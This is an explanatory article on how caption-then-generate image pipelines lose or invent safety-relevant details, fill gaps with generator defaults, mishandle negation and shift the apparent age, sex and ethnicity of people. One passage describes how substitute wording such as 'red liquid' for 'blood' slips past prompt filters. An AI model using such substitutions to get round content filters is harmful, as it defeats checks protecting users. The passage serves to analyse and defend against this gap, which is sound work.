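# Safety failures when an image is captioned and the caption is used to generate a new image

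## How a caption-then-generate system works and what counts as a safety failure

In a caption-then-generate pipeline, a captioner (an image-to-text model) writes a description of an image, and a generator (a text-to-image model) uses that description as its prompt for a new image. The generator receives no other information about the original. If the description leaves out how many people were in the room, the new image will still show some number of people. That number comes from the generator's default, which is what it tends to draw when a prompt leaves a detail open.

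Researchers were building such systems by 2022. *Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used BLIP to caption a picture and Stable Diffusion to generate a new one from the caption. Google released Whisk, a consumer product that worked the same way, in December 2024. Whisk closed on April 30, 2026, and its main features moved to Flow, another Google service, according to Google's *Whisk is moving to Flow on April 30, 2026* (2026).

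### The two models

A modern captioner has three parts, according to the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An encoder converts the pixels into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model produces text. BLIP is simpler. Its encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each, and its text decoder then predicts the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the image and the tokens so far. The caption also depends on the instruction. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) told their captioner to describe a person's activity or emotion in 50 to 60 words and ignore other aspects of the image, so a caption can follow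 the instruction and still leave out a sign on the wall.

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, developers take real images and add random noise over many steps, until little but noise remains. Step t draws the noisier image x_t from a normal distribution with mean √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} and variance β_t, where β_t sets how much noise the step adds. The model learns to predict the added noise, and therefore how to remove it. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step, while a text encoder supplies the prompt as numbers that steer each step. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, and the training data and the noise settle everything else. (Some generators instead predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts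 text. For the chain this makes no difference.)

### One photograph through the chain

In a hypothetical photograph, an elderly woman in a workshop reaches for one of three bottles on a shelf. The bottle she is reaching for has a small warning label.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The photograph's pixels | Lists of numbers describing its patches |
| Language model of the captioner | Those numbers and the instruction "describe this image" | "A woman in a workshop reaches for a bottle on a shelf." |
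| Prompt writer (in some systems) | The caption and any wishes of the user | "A woman in a sunlit workshop reaches for a glass bottle on a wooden shelf." |
| Text encoder of the generator | The prompt | Lists of numbers describing the prompt |
| Denoising | Those numbers and random noise | A new picture: a woman of about thirty, five bottles, no label |

The caption is true and the new picture fits the prompt, so someone who checked each step against the one before would find little to object to. Yet the woman is now about forty years younger and the warning is missing. The photograph is not used after the second row, so no later stage can restore what the caption left out.

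Whisk had all five stages. Google Labs, Google's unit for experimental products, explained that the Gemini model captioned the user's images and then wrote a prompt from the captions and the user's guidance. Imagen 3 generated a new image from that prompt. It did so even for small corrections, such as changing the color of a hat: "We still regenerate all the pixels from that prompt." Users could open and edit the prompt, so they might catch an omission if they compared the prompt with the original picture.

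A round trip is one pass from image to caption to new image. A loop is a series of round trips, each starting from the last output. Dogan and colleagues ran two kinds of loop, one starting from a picture and the other from a short text such as "a person feeling happy". Semantic drift is the loss or change of meaning between the original and a later image or caption. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for loss that accumulates over repeated conversions, and reports changes in position, number, color and style, as well as objects turning into other objects and new objects appearing. The workshop example shows, however, that a single round trip is enough to start semantic drift.

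### Three constructions, and a different way of working

The two halves of the chain need not be separate programs. Mollah and colleagues sort systems by how much the halves share:

- Two separate models, with text as the only link. Their example pairs the captioner LLaVA with the generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).
- A model with partly shared parts. In BLIP3-o, one network handles language and also produces visual features, and a dedicated diffusion model turns those features into a picture.
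- A unified model, meaning one model that both describes and generates images. BAGEL, Janus and Show-o belong here.

Researchers use the word "unified" loosely. Mollah and colleagues apply it to all three constructions, and *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) includes language models with a diffusion decoder attached. The narrow sense is more useful for safety because what passes between the language model and the image generator matters. In a common partly shared design, which *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) illustrates with Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, the language model passes its internal vectors to the generator. These vectors can carry details that no caption mentions, but they are much harder than a caption for a person to read or a text filter to screen.

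Any of the three can serve as a caption-then-generate pipeline. The operator only has to extract the caption, set the image aside and feed the caption back in, as Mollah and colleagues did with seven systems. A unified model can also drift, even though the same network does both jobs. In Mollah and colleagues' chess example, BAGEL was shown a chessboard and correctly answered that White was winning. When prompted to draw a board on which White wins, it produced a generic board that did not fit the prompt. This is one example from one model, but it shows that correct description does not guarantee correct drawing.

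The alternative to all three is image-conditioned generation, in which the generator receives the original image, with or without a caption. Whisk eventually offered both methods. Its Creative Mode passed captions to the generator, while its later Precise Mode used the uploaded pictures directly, according to Chaubey, who announced the update on Product Hunt. OpenAI's products have also moved toward using images directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes how GPT-4o's built-in image generation could take images as inputs and transform them, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports that edits now keep more of the original's details. An image-conditioned system can still alter a face or smudge a label, but unlike a system given only a caption, it has the original label in its input.

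### Where such chains are in use

The most obvious use is re-creating a picture in a new form. Whisk's users turned photographs and drawings into designs for plush toys, enamel pins and stickers, which were meant to resemble the originals only loosely.

Automatic creative systems run the chain as a loop without human oversight. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built one from SDXL and LLaVA. Such a system is attractive because it can work around the clock and at a scale people could not monitor. Its designers would at first expect it to stay on topic, since a model given a description of a house on a hillside should draw a house on a hillside.

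Developers also use the chain, or half of it, to make training data. A captioner can label pictures for training a generator, and a generator can turn captions into extra pictures for training other models. Li and colleagues used the full round trip to test caption quality. For each image, BLIP wrote ten candidate captions, Stable Diffusion drew a picture from each, and the researchers kept the caption whose picture was closest to the original. On a standard test set, this raised the captions' average score for agreement with human-written ones from 74.1 to 80.3. The faithfulness of the new picture therefore depends in part on the quality of the caption.

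Many people encounter only the second half of this chain, in assistants that write the image prompt for them. When OpenAI added the DALL·E 3 generator to ChatGPT in 2023, it tuned the assistant to expand vague requests with added details. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warned that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". OpenAI still rewrites prompts, and its current developer documentation gives an example. The request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". No captioner is involved here, but as in the full chain, the generator works from words that the user did not write and may never read.

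### Embedding similarity

To measure drift, researchers need a number for how alike two pictures or texts are. The usual choice rests on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or an image, such that items with similar content get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

To compute cosine similarity, you multiply the numbers in matching positions of the two lists, add up the products, and divide the total by each list's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Some studies report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

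Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose there are only two, the first standing for workshop scenery and the second for warning text. The photograph of the woman and the bottles might then be (10, 1), and the new picture without the label (10, 0). The products add up to 100, and dividing by the two lengths, about 10.05 and 10, gives a similarity of 0.995. A close-up of the label, at (1, 10), would score only 0.20 against the photograph. The numbers in a real embedding don't have such tidy meanings, but losing a detail that fills a small part of the picture can still barely change the score, even when people needed that detail.

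The score also depends on which two items it compares. Mollah and colleagues compare every later output with the original, in a test they call the Semantic Drift Protocol. Dogan and colleagues use cosine similarity to decide when a loop should stop. The loop ends once two consecutive descriptions are similar enough, or two consecutive images if it started from a picture. A loop can meet that condition even when its latest output is very different from what it started with.

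### Three kinds of safety failure

The first kind of safety failure is losing or inventing a detail that someone's safety depends on, such as the warning label, the number of tablets in a dose, or the side of the road a car is driving on. Mollah and colleagues saw a picture of four clocks turn into a picture of many clocks. That error is harmless, but the same error in a picture of tablets could mislead a patient.

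The second kind of failure is the misrepresentation of people. It can happen to one person, whose picture comes back with another face or body. Google warned users of this from the start, saying in *Whisk* (Iljic and Brichtova, 2024) that the new subject might have a different height, weight, hairstyle or skin tone. Groups can also be misrepresented through demographic drift, which is a change in the apparent age, sex or ethnicity of the people shown. Drift has to be measured over many images because a single altered face cannot reveal a pattern. Dogan and colleagues explain that if a system comes to associate an emotion or an activity with one group, and its output is then used in wellbeing assessments or safety monitoring, the stereotype can lead to unequal treatment.

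In the third kind of failure, harmful content passes because no check covers the whole process. A prompt filter blocks text before the generator makes an image, and an output filter inspects the finished image before the user sees it. In 2023, OpenAI found that harmless words could replace blocked ones, such as "red liquid" for "blood", and concluded that input filters were not enough. Its testers chose such words deliberately, but a captioner could produce them simply by describing the picture. An output filter would catch some of the resulting images, but if it checks only the new image, it cannot detect that a label has disappeared or that a real person's face has been placed in a scene that never happened. OpenAI's 2026 system checks the input image and prompt together, as well as the finished image, which closes part of this gap for image-conditioned editing.

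Whether drift causes harm depends on how the new picture is used. Suppose a novelist runs the workshop photograph through the chain to get a mood picture for a desk. The younger woman, the extra bottles and the missing label do no damage, and the novelist may like the new version better. Now suppose a factory puts the same new picture in a leaflet showing staff which bottle they must not open without gloves. Someone may burn their hands. A similarity score between the original and the new picture would be the same in both cases, so it cannot settle whether the result is harmful. A picture that keeps the original's meaning can also be harmful. If the original is a cruel image of a real person, a pipeline that preserves every detail produces a second cruel image.

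## One round trip: what the caption loses and what the generator adds

The caption "A woman in a workshop reaches for a bottle on a shelf" fits many photographs. The woman could be twenty or eighty, and the shelf could hold two bottles or thirty. A captioner may describe all of these photographs in much the same words, so the generator has to supply the missing details. A round trip can go wrong when the caption omits or garbles a detail, or when the generator fills in an unspecified detail with its default or fails to draw a specified one.

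### How much of the original can get through

Captioning can involve chance just as generation does, because a captioner that samples its words can describe one photograph in several ways. The probability of getting a particular new image x′ from an original x is a sum over every caption c that the captioner might write:

p(x′ | x) = Σ_c p(x′ | c) × p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the captioner writes caption c for the original image x, and p(x′ | c) is the probability that the generator draws image x′ from c. The original does not appear in p(x′ | c) because the generator never receives it.

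Suppose a photograph shows a mountain lake with a "no swimming" sign on the shore, and the captioner mentions the sign in three captions out of ten. Suppose the generator draws a readable sign in 80% of pictures when the prompt mentions one, and in 1% when it doesn't. The new picture then has a readable sign with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.247, or about one time in four. A generator that always drew the sign when the prompt mentioned it would raise this only to about 0.31, because seven captions in ten leave the sign out.

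Information theory has a general version of this point. The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the original X can influence the new image X′ only through the caption C, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(X; X′) ≤ I(X; C)

In words, the new image cannot contain more information about the original than the caption does. The same theorem gives I(X; X′) ≤ I(C; X′), so the new image also cannot contain more information about the original than about the caption. If the generator produces the same image for every caption, the new image contains no information about the original, even when the caption is perfect.

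Suppose lake scenes differ in only three yes/no details: whether there is a jetty, whether there is a sign, and whether anyone is in the water. If all eight possible scenes are equally likely, it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify one. The captioner reports only on the jetty: "A mountain lake with a wooden jetty." So I(X; C) is 1 bit, and at most one of the three bits can reach the new image. The generator still has to include or leave out a sign and a person in the water. Whatever rule it follows, it will match the original on both details only one time in four.

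Real details are rarely so evenly balanced, and this can make a default look better than it is. Suppose one lake photograph in fifty includes a warning sign. If captions never mention signs, a generator that draws them only on request will still match the original 49 times out of 50. But its pictures give no information about whether the original had a sign, and every mismatch is a picture that has lost its warning sign.

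The inequality counts bits regardless of their importance, so losing the jetty counts as much as losing the sign. It also sets no fixed limit on how much a caption can convey, since a long enough text could list the color of every pixel. How much of the image's information a caption keeps depends on what captioners write.

### What captions omit, misname and invent

One way to measure what a caption loses is to test which questions about the image can still be answered from it. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The images were everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes that a robot might have to act in. A model captioned each image, and a separate language model answered the questions from the caption alone, usually with the option "Cannot answer from the caption."

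GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images. When a language model answered from GPT-5's captions instead, the score fell by about 9 points. The loss was about 5 points for shopping pages, 11 for everyday photographs and 14 for robot scenes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's captions, the loss for robot scenes was 29 points. Omissions from the captions explain only part of these gaps. GPT-5 was one of two models that vetted the questions, which probably raised its score on the images, and the language model that read the captions must have made some mistakes. But the losses occurred even with long captions, which averaged about 317 words in response to the instruction "Describe this image in detail".

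Shorter captions did far worse. When Yang and colleagues asked for a very short caption, the average length fell to 21 words, and the main commercial models scored about 54 out of 100, against 79 to 90 with the detailed instruction. (The score includes a little credit for admitting that the caption has no answer.) Lengthening captions from 317 words to 471 added only about a third of a point. When the captioner was given a list of things to cover, the models tended to fill it in like a form, and scores were about 11 points lower on average than when they were asked for a very long caption. So an operator can recover a lot by asking for a paragraph instead of a line, but very little by asking for more words after that.

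Captions can omit small visual details that are decisive for how an image is used. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which studies systems that store captions as a memory of what they have seen, took 245 stored images that were each sufficient to answer a question and replaced them with captions. The captions still held enough information for the answer in 60.8% of cases with GPT-4o-mini as the captioner and 67.3% with Qwen3-VL-4B. Both are small models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best captioners. One of the lost details was that dates on a whiteboard were crossed out. A caption that mentions the dates but not the crossing-out is accurate but incomplete, and a generator working from it would most likely draw the dates as if they were still valid.

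A captioner can omit an object because it fails to detect it or because it recognizes the object but leaves it out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) distinguishes these two errors from misnaming an object and inventing one. It compares nine captioners from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes of complicated social behavior. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, matched the best-rated human descriptions and made almost none of the four kinds of error.

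That is a large improvement on the early models, one of which described a boy getting an injection as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." But the test suited captioners that summarize well. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked for one sentence and told the models to skip objects that don't help explain the scene. They counted an omission as an error only when the object was relevant. A captioner could follow this instruction, leave the sign out of its caption for the lake photograph, and get full marks.

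Longer captions leave more room for mistakes. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people compared captions with their images sentence by sentence. They found an error in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and in 26.6% of those by ShareGPT, an older captioner. For many models, the most common mistake was a wrong attribute, such as a color or texture. At a rate of 6.5%, a ten-sentence caption would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one error if errors occurred independently. A second model can't reliably catch these errors. The best checker tested scored 75.8 at telling GPT-5's wrong sentences from its right ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

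A generator handles an invented detail like any other part of its prompt, so if the captioner invents a lifeguard, the new picture will probably include one. A longer caption therefore leaves fewer gaps for the generator to fill but risks giving it more false details to draw. For a safety-critical detail, a false statement may well be worse than a gap, because the caption then seems to confirm the error in the picture.

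### Clocks and the generator's default

Clocks are a good test of the generator's defaults because a clock with hands has to show some time, even if the caption doesn't give one, and anyone can check the position of the hands.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, ran the test on 52 image models in October 2026. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks, either wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. One version of the prompt specified no time. The other three asked for the clocks to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The first of these gave the times in digits, the second described the hands in words, as in "the minute hand points exactly at the 7", and the third used the same description and attached a drawing of dials with the hands in the right places. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, including the look of the clocks and the lighting.

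The study covers 1,799 images, including a pilot and a repeat on a second platform. Two AI models, which were not given the requested times, read where each hand pointed. Their readings matched on 96.0% of the dials in the main study, and the rest went to a third model and finally to Cazzaniga. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour.

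With no time in the prompt, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images from the 52 models. Only the 20 newest models went through all four versions:

| What the prompt gave | Images | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 180 | (no target) | 69% |
| The times in digits | 180 | 34% | 21% |
| The hands described in words | 180 | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a reference drawing | 162 | 75% | 2% |

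The last row has fewer images because two models could not accept this kind of drawing. On matched images, the drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points over digits (95% interval 28 to 45). Describing the hands in words was no better than digits, and possibly slightly worse. With stricter tolerances, the success rates fell to 19% for digits, 17% for words and 69% for the drawing. On the second platform, which offered 12 of the same models, the rates were 54%, 50% and 81%, higher largely because it lacked some of the weakest models.

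In a round trip, the no-time prompt corresponds to a caption such as "three clocks on a wall". If the original clocks showed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the caption would omit those times, and the new image would most likely show three clocks at 10:10. The prompt with digits corresponds to a caption that gets every time right, but about two thirds of the new images would still have at least one wrong clock. In the inequalities, the first loss happens between X and C, and the second between C and X′. Real captions would probably do worse because, as Cazzaniga notes, other researchers have found that vision models often misread clocks.

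The models differ greatly, which the averages hide. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone, on both platforms. Seedream 5 Pro did so whenever the prompt gave the time in digits. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 in all three text-only versions. When the drawing was added, MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct images to nine out of nine, but Flux.2 Max reached only three. There were only nine images per model and version on the main platform, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be luck. Not all generators default to 10:10, so an operator can remove or introduce this problem by switching generators, without changing the captioner.

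In six pictures from the pilot, the model left the hands at 10:10 and wrote the requested time on the dial as text, for instance in the date window. Software that reads text would find the requested time, but a person glancing at the hands would miss it.

Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and Cazzaniga presumes that the models learned it from their training photographs, but the study did not test this. The study also used only three target times, one style of drawing and prompts in English, and nobody has checked by eye a sample of the dials on which the AI readers agreed. The drawing sometimes made the new dials flatter and plainer, so part of its benefit may come from making the clocks easier to draw or to read. The default to 10:10 is well supported. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used prompts that asked for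 a variety of times, and 10:10 still accounted for 48.0% of the readable clocks from Flux.2, 47.0% from Gemini Nano Banana and 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Generators also add things that the prompt doesn't require. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reported on a picture that a user made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 from a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. The model added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and Willison confirmed that the words were not in the prompt. A generator that can make up a sign can also make up an instruction, so a picture of a lake could lose its real warning and gain a sign that was never there. Generators also use defaults to fill in details about people. If a caption mentions only "a swimmer", the generator has to supply an age, sex and ethnicity.

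### Early experiments with the full round trip

In 2022, Li and colleagues used round trips to rank ten captions of each image by how closely the picture generated from each caption resembled the original, and then picked the best. Higher-ranked captions agreed better with human-written ones, across several ways of scoring captions and several measures of image similarity. One of these measures used DINO, a model trained only on images, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of similarity models trained to match pictures with text. Picking the best caption helped most on the part of the test set with unfamiliar objects, where the score rose from 78.7 to 88.8. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it rose only from 90.1 to 92.0.

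The result also held when the round trip started with text. The better pictures were the ones from which the captioner could recover the original words.

Li and colleagues summed this up by saying that the best description is the one that lets the generator re-create the image. This criterion clearly worked for choosing among ten captions from one model, but it can't establish that a caption is complete. Suppose a photograph of a watch at 10:10 is captioned "a wristwatch". The caption omits the time, but the generator draws 10:10 by default, so the new picture matches the old one. The same caption would fail for a watch at 6:50. A successful reconstruction therefore shows only that the caption and the generator's defaults together cover the picture, not that the caption covers it alone. The human-written captions used as the standard weren't guaranteed to be complete either, since people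 describing a lake may not mention its signs.

Two years later, *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used the round trip to improve captions instead of choosing among them. GPT-4V captioned a picture and DALL·E 3 drew a new one from the caption. A second copy of GPT-4V then compared the two pictures and rewrote the caption to cover the differences. This cycle ran four times. On 200 samples of everyday photographs with questions, GPT-4V answered 82.0% correctly from the image. GPT-4 answered 63.2% correctly from an ordinary caption and 65.2% from the improved one, a gain that could be noise with so few samples.

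*Learning How to Ask* contrasts cycles that start from a picture with cycles that start from words. A picture has far more detail than its caption, so a cycle that starts from a picture begins with something definite, which the caption can only summarize. In the examples, the pictures in these cycles stayed close to the original, in one case for twenty cycles. A cycle that starts from words begins with most of the details unspecified. Diesendruck and colleagues started with "a happy day". The generator had to add details to depict a particular day, the captioner described them, and the next picture added more. The pictures gradually moved from a wedding photo shoot to an ordinary walk in a garden, but none contradicted the original text because each still showed a happy day.

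Once a pipeline has set aside the photograph of the lake, the generator has only the caption to follow, just as with "a happy day". It can add swimmers, leave out the sign and change the season, and still match the caption fully.

The reassuring half of the asymmetry is less certain. Diesendruck and colleagues' method compares each new picture with the original and corrects the caption, which a plain caption-then-generate pipeline doesn't do. That step may explain much of the stability in their examples. They also showed only a handful of examples, from models that are now almost three years old.

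### When the caption mentions something absent

Suppose the captioner produces a better caption, "A mountain lake with no one swimming in it." Because this caption contains the word "swimming", a generator may add swimmers to the image.

In November 2024, Davis asked ChatGPT for a picture of a violin with strings but no bridge, the small piece of wood that holds the strings up (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, 2024). It produced a violin with a bridge. Davis pointed out the error twice and got almost the same picture each time. In the text with the second and third pictures, ChatGPT described the strings as lying flat against the body, as they would without a bridge, but the pictures did not show this. ChatGPT also failed three times to draw a bicycle with no wheels, again claiming in the text that the wheels were gone. Anyone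 relying on these descriptions would have thought the pictures matched the requests.

In July 2025, Davis (2025) repeated the experiments in a report of the same title. ChatGPT drew the violin without its bridge on the first attempt. It drew the bicycle with its front wheel at first and then without it, but never got the chain right. Of 17 requests, mostly for odd combinations rather than absences, ChatGPT had failed 11 after three tries in 2024 and failed only four of those in 2025. These are single runs by one person, but they show that a failure that looked persistent one year can be gone the next.

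Some image generators still handle negation poorly. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven open model configurations on 4,800 prompts and made 211,200 images. They paired prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" and required a cup in both cases, so that a model could not pass by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. The drop depended heavily on what the prompt negated. Success fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for color, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for whether two objects were near each other. Of all failed statements in the benchmark, 41.5% failed because the image contained what the prompt had ruled out.

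The color score of 31.3% is well below chance. The benchmark uses ten colors, so a generator that ignored the requested color and picked one of the ten at random would avoid red about nine times in ten. Missing or extra cups cannot explain the low score, because 85.0% of the pictures passed when the prompt asked for the color. Mentioning red seems to have made red cups more likely, even with "non-" in front. But a cup might be red by default, and Elfatairy and colleagues did not run the plain prompt "a cup", which would settle this. If mentioning red did have this effect, a caption that truthfully reports an absence can do more harm than one that doesn't mention the absent thing at all.

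*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared open and commercial generators and found that they mostly draw the scene as if the "no" in the prompt were missing. Its automatic score is how strongly a thing appears when the prompt asks for it minus how strongly it appears when the prompt rules it out, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the negation changed nothing. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. The automatic labels agreed with human ones only 42% of the time, so the human ratings are better evidence. People still saw the ruled-out thing in 87.3% of pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. Reversal, where the thing appeared only when the prompt ruled it out, occurred in 3 of 600 cases.

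The open models did best when the prompt replaced the negation with an opposite, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and worst with phrases like "no streetlights". So "a deserted lake" may work better than "a lake with no swimmers", though the scores were poor for every wording.

The newest OpenAI generator in either study is GPT-Image-1.5, and OpenAI has since released better ones. Given how GPT 2.5 handled the clocks, it may well handle absences too, but clock times and missing objects are different tasks. For now the risk is clearest with open models, and it matters most when the absence is the hazard. For example, a photograph in a safety report might show a platform with no guard rail. If the captioner correctly writes "a high platform with no guard rail" but the generator draws the rail anyway, the platform in the new image looks safe.

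## How the people in the picture change: age, sex and ethnicity

A caption such as "a person laughing at a party" doesn't specify age, sex or ethnicity, so the image generator fills them in with its defaults. Dogan and colleagues captioned and regenerated enough photographs to measure how these traits changed as a result.

### One round trip for each of thousands of photographs

The photographs came from two collections that people had already labeled. RAF-DB supplied about 15,300 close-up faces, sorted into seven emotions including "neutral". PHASE supplied everyday scenes, about 16,000 for emotions and 13,500 for activities, with labels for what people are doing or feeling and for their apparent age, sex and skin tone. LLaVA-NeXT, a fairly small captioning model, described each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new picture from the description.

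The instruction was to describe the person's emotion or activity, "ignoring other aspects such as the fact that the image is a closeup". Most captions used "person" or "they", even when the person looked male or female in the photograph, and few gave an age or ethnicity. LLaVA-NeXT then labeled the people in the new pictures by choosing from short lists, such as "male, female, unsure". These labels record only how a person looks, so "female" here means female-presenting.

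| Photographs | Trait | Originals | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, happiness | Female | 59.14% | 91.96% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Asian | 16.37% | 0.65% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Black | 8.18% | 19.73% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Aged 40 or over | 24.98% | 7.86% |
| RAF-DB, anger | Female | 33.9% | 84.4% |
| PHASE, happiness | Female | 50.4% | 77.2% |
| PHASE, happiness | Younger | 20.04% | 65.13% |
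| PHASE, dance and music | Female | 22.80% | 66.24% |
| PHASE, dance and music | Younger | 33.05% | 85.78% |
| PHASE, sports | Female | 9.3% | 19.9% |

The figures with one decimal place are calculated from image counts that Dogan and colleagues give for a later test. For happiness in PHASE, their text repeats the RAF-DB percentages, 59.14% and 91.96%, which don't match these counts. The original images show 3,465 women and 3,415 men, and the new ones show 5,332 women and 1,573 men, so the share of women rises from 50.4% to 77.2%.

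Dogan and colleagues' overlap score, the weighted Jaccard index, supports the counts. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For 50.4% and 77.2% female, it is (50.4 + 22.8) / (77.2 + 49.6) = 0.577, and they report 0.576 for PHASE. The other pair gives 0.506, their score for RAF-DB, so the larger jump occurred only in RAF-DB.

The new pictures showed younger people for every emotion and for most activities. The activities without a clear change in age had 60 images or fewer. The new pictures also showed more women for every emotion, although the increase for fear in PHASE could be chance, since it is based on only 68 images. In RAF-DB, Asian faces nearly disappeared. Otherwise, changes in ethnicity varied by emotion. The Black share rose for happiness and anger, while the white share rose for surprise, fear, disgust and neutral faces,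 reaching 98.83% for disgust. In PHASE, skin tone mostly changed little.

### How much of the old face reaches the new one

A simple formula explains why the shares move. Let m be the fraction of captions that carry the trait, and suppose that the generator follows those captions and uses its default for the rest. Then:

output share = m × input share + (1 − m) × generator's default

This is the general probability formula for a round trip, with the captions sorted into two groups. Suppose 60% of the people in a collection are women, the generator draws a woman 95% of the time when the caption leaves sex open, and one caption in five states the sex. The share of women in the new pictures is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%. Subtracting the input share from both sides gives the drift:

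drift = (1 − m) × (generator's default − input share)

A stable share of each age, sex or ethnic group does not prove that the people in the pictures stayed the same. Shares stay stable if every caption states the trait, but also if the collection happens to match the mix the generator produces by default. In that case, the generator could replace every face with an unrelated one without changing the shares.

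Cohen's kappa fills this gap because it compares each new picture with its own original:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if every face keeps its label and 0 if the labels match only as often as they would if the new pictures were shuffled among the originals. For sex in RAF-DB's happy faces, kappa was 0.0857. Shuffling alone would give matching labels for about 58% of the photographs, because both sets contain many women. The observed kappa implies that about 61% matched.

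The shares and kappa together imply that about 95% of photographs of women and about 87.5% of photographs of men led to a generated picture of a woman. (This calculation ignores the few faces labeled "unsure".) So the sex of the person in the original made very little difference to the sex of the new face.

Because the share of women rose from 59% to 92%, many labels must have changed, and kappa could be at most about 0.22. The measured value is low even for that range. For comparison, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 for four people judging sex in the same set of generated images.

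The 7.5-point difference between 95% and 87.5% is m. In general, if p is the input share and q the output share, then

m = κ × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] / [2p(1 − p)]

and the mixture formula then yields the default. Applied to the share of women in four of the groups, this gives:

| Photographs | Kappa for sex | Implied m | Implied default (female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, happiness | 0.086 | 8% | 95% |
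| PHASE, happiness | 0.181 | 18% | 83% |
| PHASE, dance and music | 0.143 | 24% | 80% |
| PHASE, sports | 0.264 | 40% | 27% |

Most sports captions used "person" or "they", yet m for sports was 40%, probably because a caption can carry a trait indirectly. A caption describing someone in a helmet and shoulder pads on a football field will probably produce an image of a man, whatever pronoun it uses. The default is therefore an average over different captions, so the values in the table are rough. Even so, they suggest that RAF-DB drifted more than PHASE because a close-up face offers few such clues to a captioner instructed to describe only the emotion.

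The sports row also explains a result that surprised Dogan and colleagues. The share of women roughly doubled, although they had expected the chain to follow the stereotype that links sports with men. The generator's default of 27% women is still mostly male, but the original photographs were even more male, so the share of women rose. Because drift moves toward the generator's default, whether it follows or goes against a stereotype depends on the original collection.

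In Dogan and colleagues' small test of the loop that starts from text, the people in the pictures were mostly female, young and light-skinned, as the formula predicts when m is zero.

### Defaults differ between subjects and between generators

Prompts about jobs have the opposite effect and produce mostly men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 images from neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", for 20 occupations. Face-analysis software classified 76.4% of the people as men. Even for ten occupations in which women have historically been the majority, such as librarian and hair stylist, it classified 57.6% as men. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US labor statistics the paper used, but only 1% to 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model.

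The male share was 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for 3 Medium, so an upgrade could make the skew worse or better. The white share rose from 56.7% to 62.0%. Gupta and Brown checked the software's sex labels by hand on only 50 images, of which 48 matched, but an error rate near 4% could not produce a 76% majority. They did not test 3.5 Large, the model in Dogan and colleagues' chain. Still, an operator who ran staff photographs through a related generator should expect drift toward men with captions like "a scientist at work", and might well get drift toward women if the same people were captioned "a happy person".

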